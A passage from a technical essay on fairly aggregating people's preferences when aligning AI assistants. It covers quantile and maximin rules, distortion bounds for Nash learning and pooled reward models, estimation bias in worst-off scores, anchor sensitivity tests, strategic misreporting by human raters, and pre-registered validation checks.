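| Highest quantile for all | 0.019 | 0.536 | 0.063 | 0.647 |

The rule that seeks the highest quantile for everyone produces the least inequality in both settings, but Borda does slightly better on Nash welfare in the second. Leximin's poor results confirm that arbitrary multipliers can ruin an egalitarian rule.

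However, both measures use zero-one scores, which discard differences in the multipliers as meaningless. If someone had a large multiplier because accidents really hurt them more, leximin on raw rewards would be right to respond to it, but doing so would worsen its results in the table. The comparison also leaves out leximin on zero-one scores, the obvious rival when results are measured in those scores.

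Alamdari and colleagues sampled 500,000 random policies per environment to estimate the ranks, and they say that going beyond thousands of people, states and actions needs better algorithms. A language model has far more possible responses than that, most of them gibberish, so beating half of all policies would be weak evidence that a policy is good. A builder could instead sample responses from the untuned model and compute, for each person, a new response's percentile among those samples.

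### Equal ranks are also a comparison

Quantile fairness assumes no common unit, but it treats two people at the same percentile as equally well served. Suppose Ana finds 90 of 100 sampled responses useful and Ben finds 10 useful. At the 50th percentile, Ana gets a useful answer and Ben gets a useless one, yet maximin on percentiles counts them as equally well off. The stakes objection to treating people's ranges as equal therefore also applies to treating their ranks as equal.

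Ranks also depend on the list of options, though less than zero-one scores do. If the policy can mix responses and only A, B and C are available, zero-one maximin and the highest-quantile rule both give Ana and Ben an average reward of 1 each. With E on the list, zero-one maximin gives Ana 1.82 and Ben 0.18, and the highest-quantile rule gives them 1.37 and 0.63. With either method, the builder should remove unacceptable responses.

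### What comparisons can guarantee about average welfare

A builder might give up on finding the worst-off person and ask how much welfare a method can lose by relying on comparisons. Distortion measures this loss:

distortion = best achievable average welfare / average welfare obtained

The distortion of a method is this ratio in the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 2 means the method always achieves at least half of the best possible average. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate distortion for people whose utilities lie between 0 and 1 and who choose y over y′ with probability sigmoid(β(u_i(y) − u_i(y′))). The parameter β is the same for everyone and measures how reliably people choose the better response.

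Their best result is for Nash learning from human feedback, a training method that treats alignment as a game between two policies. It looks for a policy that no other permitted policy beats more than half the time. With unlimited data, its distortion is at most

(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

If people choose their least favourite response over their favourite in 1% of comparisons, β is about 4.6 and the distortion is at most 2.34, so the method gets at least 43% of the best possible average.

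No method can guarantee a better result if each person supplies only one comparison. Suppose 2.3% of people get a utility of 1 from response a and 0 from every other response, while everyone else gets 0 from a and 0.01 from each of the others. The small group chooses a 99% of the time, and the majority chooses against it slightly more than half the time. Because the majority is so much larger, a wins exactly 50% of its contests. All the other contests are even too, so the data can't distinguish a from the other responses, even though its average utility is 0.023 and theirs is 0.010. The loss arises because the sigmoid flattens out, so a strong preference affects the win rate less than its size would justify.

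Standard training with a pooled reward model does worse. If the policy can move any distance from the starting model, the distortion is at most the square of the bound above, or about 5.5 in the same example. If the policy has to stay close to the starting model, as it usually does in practice, the distortion can grow exponentially with β. This can happen when most comparisons involve a response that the starting model almost never writes. The reward model then fits those comparisons at the expense of the responses that the policy can choose between. For some ways of selecting the pairs, the distortion is unbounded.

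### The groupwise extension

A policy can do well on average and still serve some groups badly. Brodkey and colleagues extended the guarantee to every group on a list fixed in advance, even when the groups overlap. Their policy takes the user's group as an input and, with enough data, keeps each group's distortion within the bound for Nash learning. The data needed grows only logarithmically with the number of groups, but it also grows as the smallest group shrinks. If nearly all members of a group share a favourite response that the policy is free to choose, the group's distortion approaches 1.

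They tested the method on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people in six overlapping groups. The largest distortion in any group averaged 1.08 with the new method and 1.28 with ordinary Nash learning. Choosing a coffee at random gave 1.12, so Nash learning on the whole population left the worst-served group worse off than no training. In a second test, a language model playing different personas rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" The figures were 1.07 for the new method, 1.36 for Nash learning and 1.74 for random choice. The main tests used noiseless choices, which the theory's guarantees don't cover. With β set to 4, the coffee figures were 1.09 for the new method and 1.27 for Nash learning.

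Both papers assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1. This is weaker than the zero-one rule because nobody's best response has to reach 1, so people may have different amounts at stake. But the common β measures everyone's utilities in units of choice noise, so a careless rater's preferences count as weak. The distortion ratio also depends on where zero is set. Average utilities of 0.2 and 0.1 give a distortion of 2, but adding 0.5 to everyone's utilities reduces it to 1.17.

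Even the groupwise guarantee covers only the average within each group, so one member can do very badly while the group does well on average. Gölz and colleagues leave open whether their framework can be extended to measure fairness.

### When to give up a weak anchor

Rescaling is better than a weak anchor when people have similar amounts at stake and disagree about the anchor. For example, when colleagues choose a format for shared meeting notes, none of them will suffer much from the wrong one. Giving each person's preferences the same range is easier to defend than a judgment about whose "acceptable" is stricter. The list of formats is also short and fixed, so nobody can change the scores by adding a terrible one.

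When stakes differ widely, even a rough anchor is usually better than none. Suppose a builder's estimates of people's units could be wrong by a factor of two, but the assistant matters ten times as much to Ben as to Ana. The anchored scores still show most of that difference, whereas zero-one scores and percentiles remove all of it. For medical or legal questions, asking whether an answer was good enough to use therefore seems a better basis for maximin than any rescaling, even though people understand the question differently.

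Percentiles are most useful when the builder trusts the order of each person's preferences but not the size of the gaps between them, and can sample from a fixed source of acceptable responses. The proportional veto core is better when the aim is to protect minorities and individual reward estimates are too noisy for maximin. Nash welfare of gains is another option if everyone gains over a reference response, because multiplying each person's rewards by a different positive constant doesn't change which response it selects.

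The distortion results are useful to a builder who has only one comparison per person, which is too little to estimate anyone's rewards. The builder can name the groups that matter and use the groupwise method to protect each group's average. The method cannot give priority to the worst-off group because it never compares groups.

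## Aggregating the anchored scores and testing the result

A builder who has kept an anchor has a score for every person and every candidate response. But every score contains some error, and maximin depends on the most extreme score, which often has the largest error.

### Why the lowest score is usually too low

Suppose an assistant serves everyone equally well, so every true score is 0, and each estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one unit. On average, the lowest estimate is about −1.5 among 10 people, −2.5 among 100 and −3.2 among 1,000. It falls below 0 because anyone's downward error can set a new minimum, and if an upward error lifts the lowest person, someone else becomes the lowest. *Identification and Inference with Min-over-max Estimators* (2022) derives this bias from Jensen's inequality, and *Stylized Meta-Album* (2025) shows the same effect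 for image classifiers, where adding groups lowers the expected accuracy of the worst group.

The lowest estimate also often belongs to the wrong person. If one of 100 people is truly at −1 and the rest are at 0, that person has the lowest estimate only about 8% of the time. If that person is at −3, this rises to about 68%. People who gave few ratings are especially likely to have the lowest estimate. If half of 100 equally well-served people gave a quarter as many ratings as the others, their errors are twice as large, and one of them has the lowest estimate about 99% of the time.

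The builder should therefore check whether people's scores really differ before looking for the worst-off. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that common measures of disparity between groups overstate it, most of all when some groups are small. This happens because the expected variance of the estimates is the true variance plus the average error variance. If 100 scores have a variance of 1.2 and the average error variance is 1, the true variance is about 0.2. In a test on income data, differences in a model's performance between groups were significant under ordinary methods, but not after Lum and colleagues corrected for error.

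Scoring errors also affect training. GRPO, a common training method, generates several responses to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) notes that a language model judge may score the same response differently when only its presentation changes, and that such errors can lead training to discourage a response it should reward. If the error in a response's lead over the average is typically as large as the lead itself, the response will score below average about 16% of the time.

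### What each remedy costs the worst-off

The table compares the minimum with two scores that average over more people. It gives expected values for 100 people with errors of one unit. The last row splits them into four groups of 25.

| Score to maximise | Everyone truly at 0 | One person at −3, the rest at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest individual score | −2.5 | −3.2 |
| Average of the lowest ten | −1.7 | −1.9 |
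| Lowest of the four group averages | −0.21 | −0.25 |

Group averages are the most accurate, but they hardly change when one person is badly served. Small groups are also hard to measure. In the guarantee that Brodkey and colleagues prove, the error shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons from the group, so a group with 1% of the population has about five times the error of one with 25%. The guarantee is also weaker for groups whose members disagree. If people choose their least favourite response over their favourite 1% of the time, each point that members lose by sharing one policy instead of getting their own favourites can add about 1.3 further points to the group's loss. Leaving out small groups would make the numbers look better, but Lum and colleagues warn that it could further marginalise people who are already marginalised.

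Averaging the lowest tenth is a compromise that economists have studied in other settings. Fan, Qi and Xu (2025), in *Policy Learning with α-Expected Welfare*, choose policies by the average outcome of the worst-off share α of the population. This rule is the ordinary average when α is 1 and approaches maximin as α approaches 0. In data from a job-training experiment, policies aimed at the bottom 25% or 30% did well by a range of measures, while policies aimed at the bottom 80% or at everyone could cause large losses for the bottom 25%. *Stylized Meta-Album* likewise reports that, when there were many groups, choosing classifiers by their average performance on their three worst groups gave fairer results.

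In the example with 100 people, the average of the lowest ten scores varies about half as much between samples as the minimum does. But one person's very bad outcome counts for only a tenth of that average. If one option puts one person at −4 and nine at 0, and another puts all ten at −0.5, the first option ranks higher, because its average is −0.4.

The builder can also shrink people's scores towards the population average, as Raj does with offsets and slopes. Suppose true scores average 0 and have a standard deviation of 0.5. If Ben's estimate is −3 with a standard error of 1, it shrinks to −0.6. If Ana's is −1.5 with a standard error of 0.5, it shrinks to −0.75, so Ana now looks worse off than Ben. Shrinking makes the scores more accurate on average, but if Ben's true score is −3, he loses priority because he gave too few ratings for a precise estimate.

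Pessimistic bounds, like those that Zhong and colleagues use for several parties, err in the opposite direction. Suppose the builder subtracts twice the error from each score. If Ben scores 0 with an error of 1 and Ana scores −1 with an error of 0.25, their lower bounds are −2 and −1.5. Ben then gets priority mainly because the builder knows little about him, and Ana may lose out even though the data clearly show she is badly served.

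The best remedy is to collect more ratings from the people near the bottom. If Ben gives sixteen times as many ratings, his error falls to 0.25 and shrinkage preserves 80% of his deviation from the average. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studies how to spend a limited budget this way. An AI model predicts everyone's choices between responses, and human answers replace some of the predictions. Their algorithm requests each answer where the expected gain in welfare is largest, giving extra weight to people whose preferences the data represent poorly. In one of their settings, the same improvement counts about four times as much for someone whose data have an accuracy score of 0.6 as for someone with a score of 0.9.

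With human answers for 20% of the comparisons, the method improved accuracy both on average and for the worst-represented tenth of people. Policies trained on this mix of human answers and AI predictions closed 75–86% of the gap between training on AI predictions alone and training on correct answers for every comparison. However, the training tests used synthetic preferences, and people who are poorly represented in the data are not necessarily poorly served. A builder could still use the approach to decide whom to ask next.

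For most systems, I would maximise the average of the lowest tenth and collect extra ratings from anyone who might belong there. To report the worst-off person's score, the builder can use one part of the data to identify that person and another part to compute the score, a method called cross-fitting. With 100 people who all have a true score of 0, this gives 0 on average, instead of the −2.5 that comes from using the same data for both steps. But cross-fitting can miss real hardship, because it often picks the wrong person. If one person is at −1, the rest are at 0, and the estimates used to identify the worst-off person have an error of one unit, the expected result is only −0.08.

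### Testing how much depends on the anchor

Collecting more ratings of the responses does not correct an error in the anchor. In the earlier example with responses P and Q, Ben rated the two common items at 40 and 60, and maximin picked Q, whose lowest rescaled score was 0.35 against 0.20 for P. Suppose Ben's rating of the poor item should have been 35. His score for P is then (44 − 35)/(60 − 35), or 0.36, and the choice returns to P, by 0.36 to 0.35. The same happens for any correct rating below about 35.4. If the error in Ben's rating is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 points, there is about an 18% chance that the correct rating is that low.

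Ana's and Ben's other anchor ratings are uncertain as well. If each of their four ratings of the common items could be 5 points lower, unchanged or 5 points higher, there are 81 combinations. P wins in 16 and ties with Q in one. Ben's rating of the poor item is 35 in all 16 combinations where P wins, so the builder should remeasure that rating first.

With more people, the builder can run the test by simulation:

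1. For each person, draw an offset and a slope from the range that the person's answers to the common items allow.
2. Recompute everybody's scores and apply the aggregation rule.
3. Record which option wins and who is worst off.
4. Repeat a few thousand times and report the share of draws in which the winner changes.

The builder should draw each person's offset and slope together, because their errors are related. Lowering Ben's rating of the poor item from 40 to 35 lowers his offset by 5 points but raises his slope from 20 to 25.

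The builder should then keep the anchors fixed and vary the ratings of the responses. If the winner changes in 30% of draws when the anchors vary and in 2% when the ratings vary, the result depends mainly on the anchors. In the small example, the result is sensitive to both. Raising Ben's rating of P from 44 to 48 would also make P win, by 0.40 to 0.35.

Random draws can miss errors that a whole group shares. If speakers of one language read a common item as ten points worse than everyone else does, errors drawn separately for each speaker will mostly cancel out and fail to reproduce that shared difference. The builder should also shift the anchors of each large group together and find the smallest shift that changes the winner.

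Reporting how often the winner changes is better than calculating an interval for the lowest score from the same simulation. Lum and colleagues show that simple resampling (the bootstrap) gives poor intervals for measures like the lowest score, because it adds errors to those already in the data. With 100 equally well-served people, the lowest resampled score would average about −3.5, even further from the truth than −2.5.

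Mixing the options makes the result less sensitive to an error in the anchors. If the policy can use both P and Q, the best mixture uses P 21% of the time with the original anchors and gives Ana and Ben a score of 0.44 each. With Ben's poor item at 35, the best mixture uses P 39% of the time. This error reverses a choice between P and Q, but it changes P's share of the best mixture by only 18 percentage points.

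### People can gain by misreporting

Some errors may be deliberate. Suppose people report their own scores, Ana tells the truth, and Ben knows that the builder uses maximin.

| Ben's report | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True scores | 0 | 1 | 2 | B |
| Every score lowered by 3 | −3 | −2 | −1 | C |
| Distances from C tripled | −4 | −1 | 2 | C |

Either lie gets Ben his favourite response, C. A reference response cancels the first lie, but Ben can still understate his gains, as he can with payments. Common items don't stop Ben from gaining by lying either. If his honest rating of the poor item is 35, he can report 40 to get Q, which he prefers to P.

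*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves that the maximin method of Chakraborty and colleagues can be manipulated in this way. A method is strategyproof if nobody can do better by lying, whatever the others report. In the paper's example, response a is worth 1/2 to each of two raters, while response b is worth 3/4 to the first rater and 3/8 to the second. Maximin picks a. If the first rater pretends that a is worth 0, the lowest reported value for a falls to 0 and maximin picks b, which gives this rater 3/4 instead of 1/2. To tell this lie when comparing the two responses directly, the rater would choose b about 68% of the time instead of 56%.

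They also prove that, in the worst case, a strategyproof method with k raters achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average welfare. The proof builds on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, under which a strategyproof voting rule with at least three possible winners must follow a single voter.

Their own method takes the median of the raters' weights on each feature of a response, with an allowance for uncertainty. The most a rater can gain by lying then shrinks as the number of comparisons grows. The method requires a system that can vary each feature independently, which seems hard for a language model. It also aims at average welfare. If two raters out of three want short answers, the median favours short answers however badly the third needs long ones, so an egalitarian can't adopt the method unchanged.

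Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, use rules that ignore the strength of people's preferences. One rule holds a vote on each choice between two responses. Another makes each choice as a randomly drawn person would. Both are strategyproof in their model, where each person's reward is a weighted sum of known features. But random selection can lose almost all the achievable welfare when a small group cares strongly and a large majority leans slightly the other way. The loss was limited in their data on kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot responses and trolley problems, because such extreme conflicts did not arise. These conflicts still matter to an egalitarian builder, because they are where a minority most needs protection.

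Removing the scale from people's reports prevents only some kinds of misreporting. *Multi-Dimensional Matching* (Aldridge, 2026) studies an algorithm that assigns products to shoppers and aims to maximise Nash welfare. Unlike Nash welfare itself, an earlier version of the algorithm depended on the scale of people's reports, and doubling one shopper's report could reduce the result from a positive value to zero. Aldridge fixed this by rescaling every report to the same length. Even then, in one example, a shopper could raise their utility from 6.04 to 6.38 by misstating which features they cared about.

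No published method seems to combine maximin with a strong guarantee of honest ratings. The builder can reduce the temptation to lie by having people with no stake in the outcome rate the common items. Maximising the average of the lowest tenth of scores, rather than the single lowest score, also limits how much one liar can change the result. The builder can also check the ratings of anyone who claims that every answer is useless but uses the assistant every day, although that person may simply have no alternative.

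### Each prompt or each person's average

The builder can apply maximin to each prompt separately or to each person's average over all prompts. The two versions protect different people, as these scores for ten prompts show:

| Person | Scores | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 on odd prompts, 10 on even ones | 6 | 2 |
| Ben | 10 on odd prompts, 2 on even ones | 6 | 2 |
| Chloe | 3 on every prompt | 3 | 3 |
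| Dan | −10 on one prompt, 10 on the others | 8 | −10 |

If the builder looks at each prompt separately, the worst-off person is Dan on one prompt and Ana or Ben on the others. Chloe has by far the lowest average, but she never gets priority because somebody always does worse than her. This version hides the complaints of people who are consistently served poorly but never worst, such as someone who always gets slightly clumsy answers in their own language.

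Averaging each person's scores gives Chloe priority and makes Dan look best served. But if Dan's one bad answer was wrong advice about a drug dose, nine good answers about recipes do not make up for it. Averaging hides rare disasters like this, especially when the scores understate how bad they are.

A person's average score over many prompts is easier to measure accurately than their score on one prompt. If each prompt's score has an independent error of one unit, averaging over 100 prompts reduces the error to 0.1. Among 100 people whose true scores are equal, the lowest measured average is then about 0.25 too low, while the lowest measured score on a single prompt is about 2.5 too low. Averaging does not remove an error in a person's anchor, because the same error affects every prompt.

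The choice also depends on who receives the answers. If Ana asks a private question, Ben has no grounds to complain about the reply, and applying maximin to both of them would let his tastes affect an answer he never sees. Each person's average should cover the prompts they send, weighted by how often they send each kind. Applying maximin to single prompts makes more sense when many people receive the same answer, as with a public health notice.

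For most assistants, the best rule seems to be maximin over averages with a limit on very bad answers. For instance, the builder could require that nobody gets an answer below the low anchor on more than one medical prompt in a thousand. This would protect Dan while still taking Chloe into account.

Wojtowicz and colleagues maximise a weighted sum of people's welfare while keeping each person's average welfare above a floor. They measure welfare as a gain over choosing at random. In data from 2,387 people who compared chatbot responses, some people did worse than random choice under the plain sum, pooled training and the random-person rule. The floors prevented this but lowered average welfare, and most of the reduction came from a small number of people.

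The solution is the same as maximising a sum with extra weight for those who would otherwise fall below their floor. These extra weights also help check the anchor. If three people out of 2,000 have nearly all the extra weight, the builder should check their anchors first.

### Checks before accepting the result

The builder should set pass marks for these checks before seeing which policy wins.

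**Do repeated ratings agree?** If a person's two ratings of the same item typically differ by 7 points, each rating has an error of about 5. That is too much for Ben's poor item, where an error of less than 5 points can switch the choice. Averaging four ratings would halve the error and reduce the chance of a switch from 18% to about 3%, if the errors are independent. The repeats should be days apart so people don't just remember their first answer.

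**Do the common items keep their order?** Nearly everyone should rate the good item above the poor one. Even for Ben, whose ratings are only 20 points apart, errors of 5 points would reverse the order only about twice in a thousand. If a tenth of some group reverses it, those people are probably reading the items differently, and the builder should replace the items. This check can't detect a shift shared by a whole group if the order stays the same.

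**Does a second anchor identify the same worst-off group?** The builder could compare the ten people who score lowest when anchored on the common items with the ten who score lowest when anchored on the "good enough to use" question. With 100 people, two unrelated lists would share one name on average, so an overlap of seven or eight is good evidence that both anchors measure something real. The anchors should use different kinds of questions. If both use a slider, the lists may overlap only because the same people rate harshly.

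**Do interviews confirm who is worst off?** The builder should interview the people identified as worst off along with a random sample of other users, using interviewers who don't know which group each person belongs to. The interviewers should ask about specific events, such as whether an answer was unusable and what the person did next. They should not tell anyone that complaints lead to priority. If the supposed worst-off report no more failures than the others, their low scores probably came from noise or a bad anchor. If people in the random sample describe serious failures despite high scores, the scale has missed those failures, perhaps because these people have learned to expect little.
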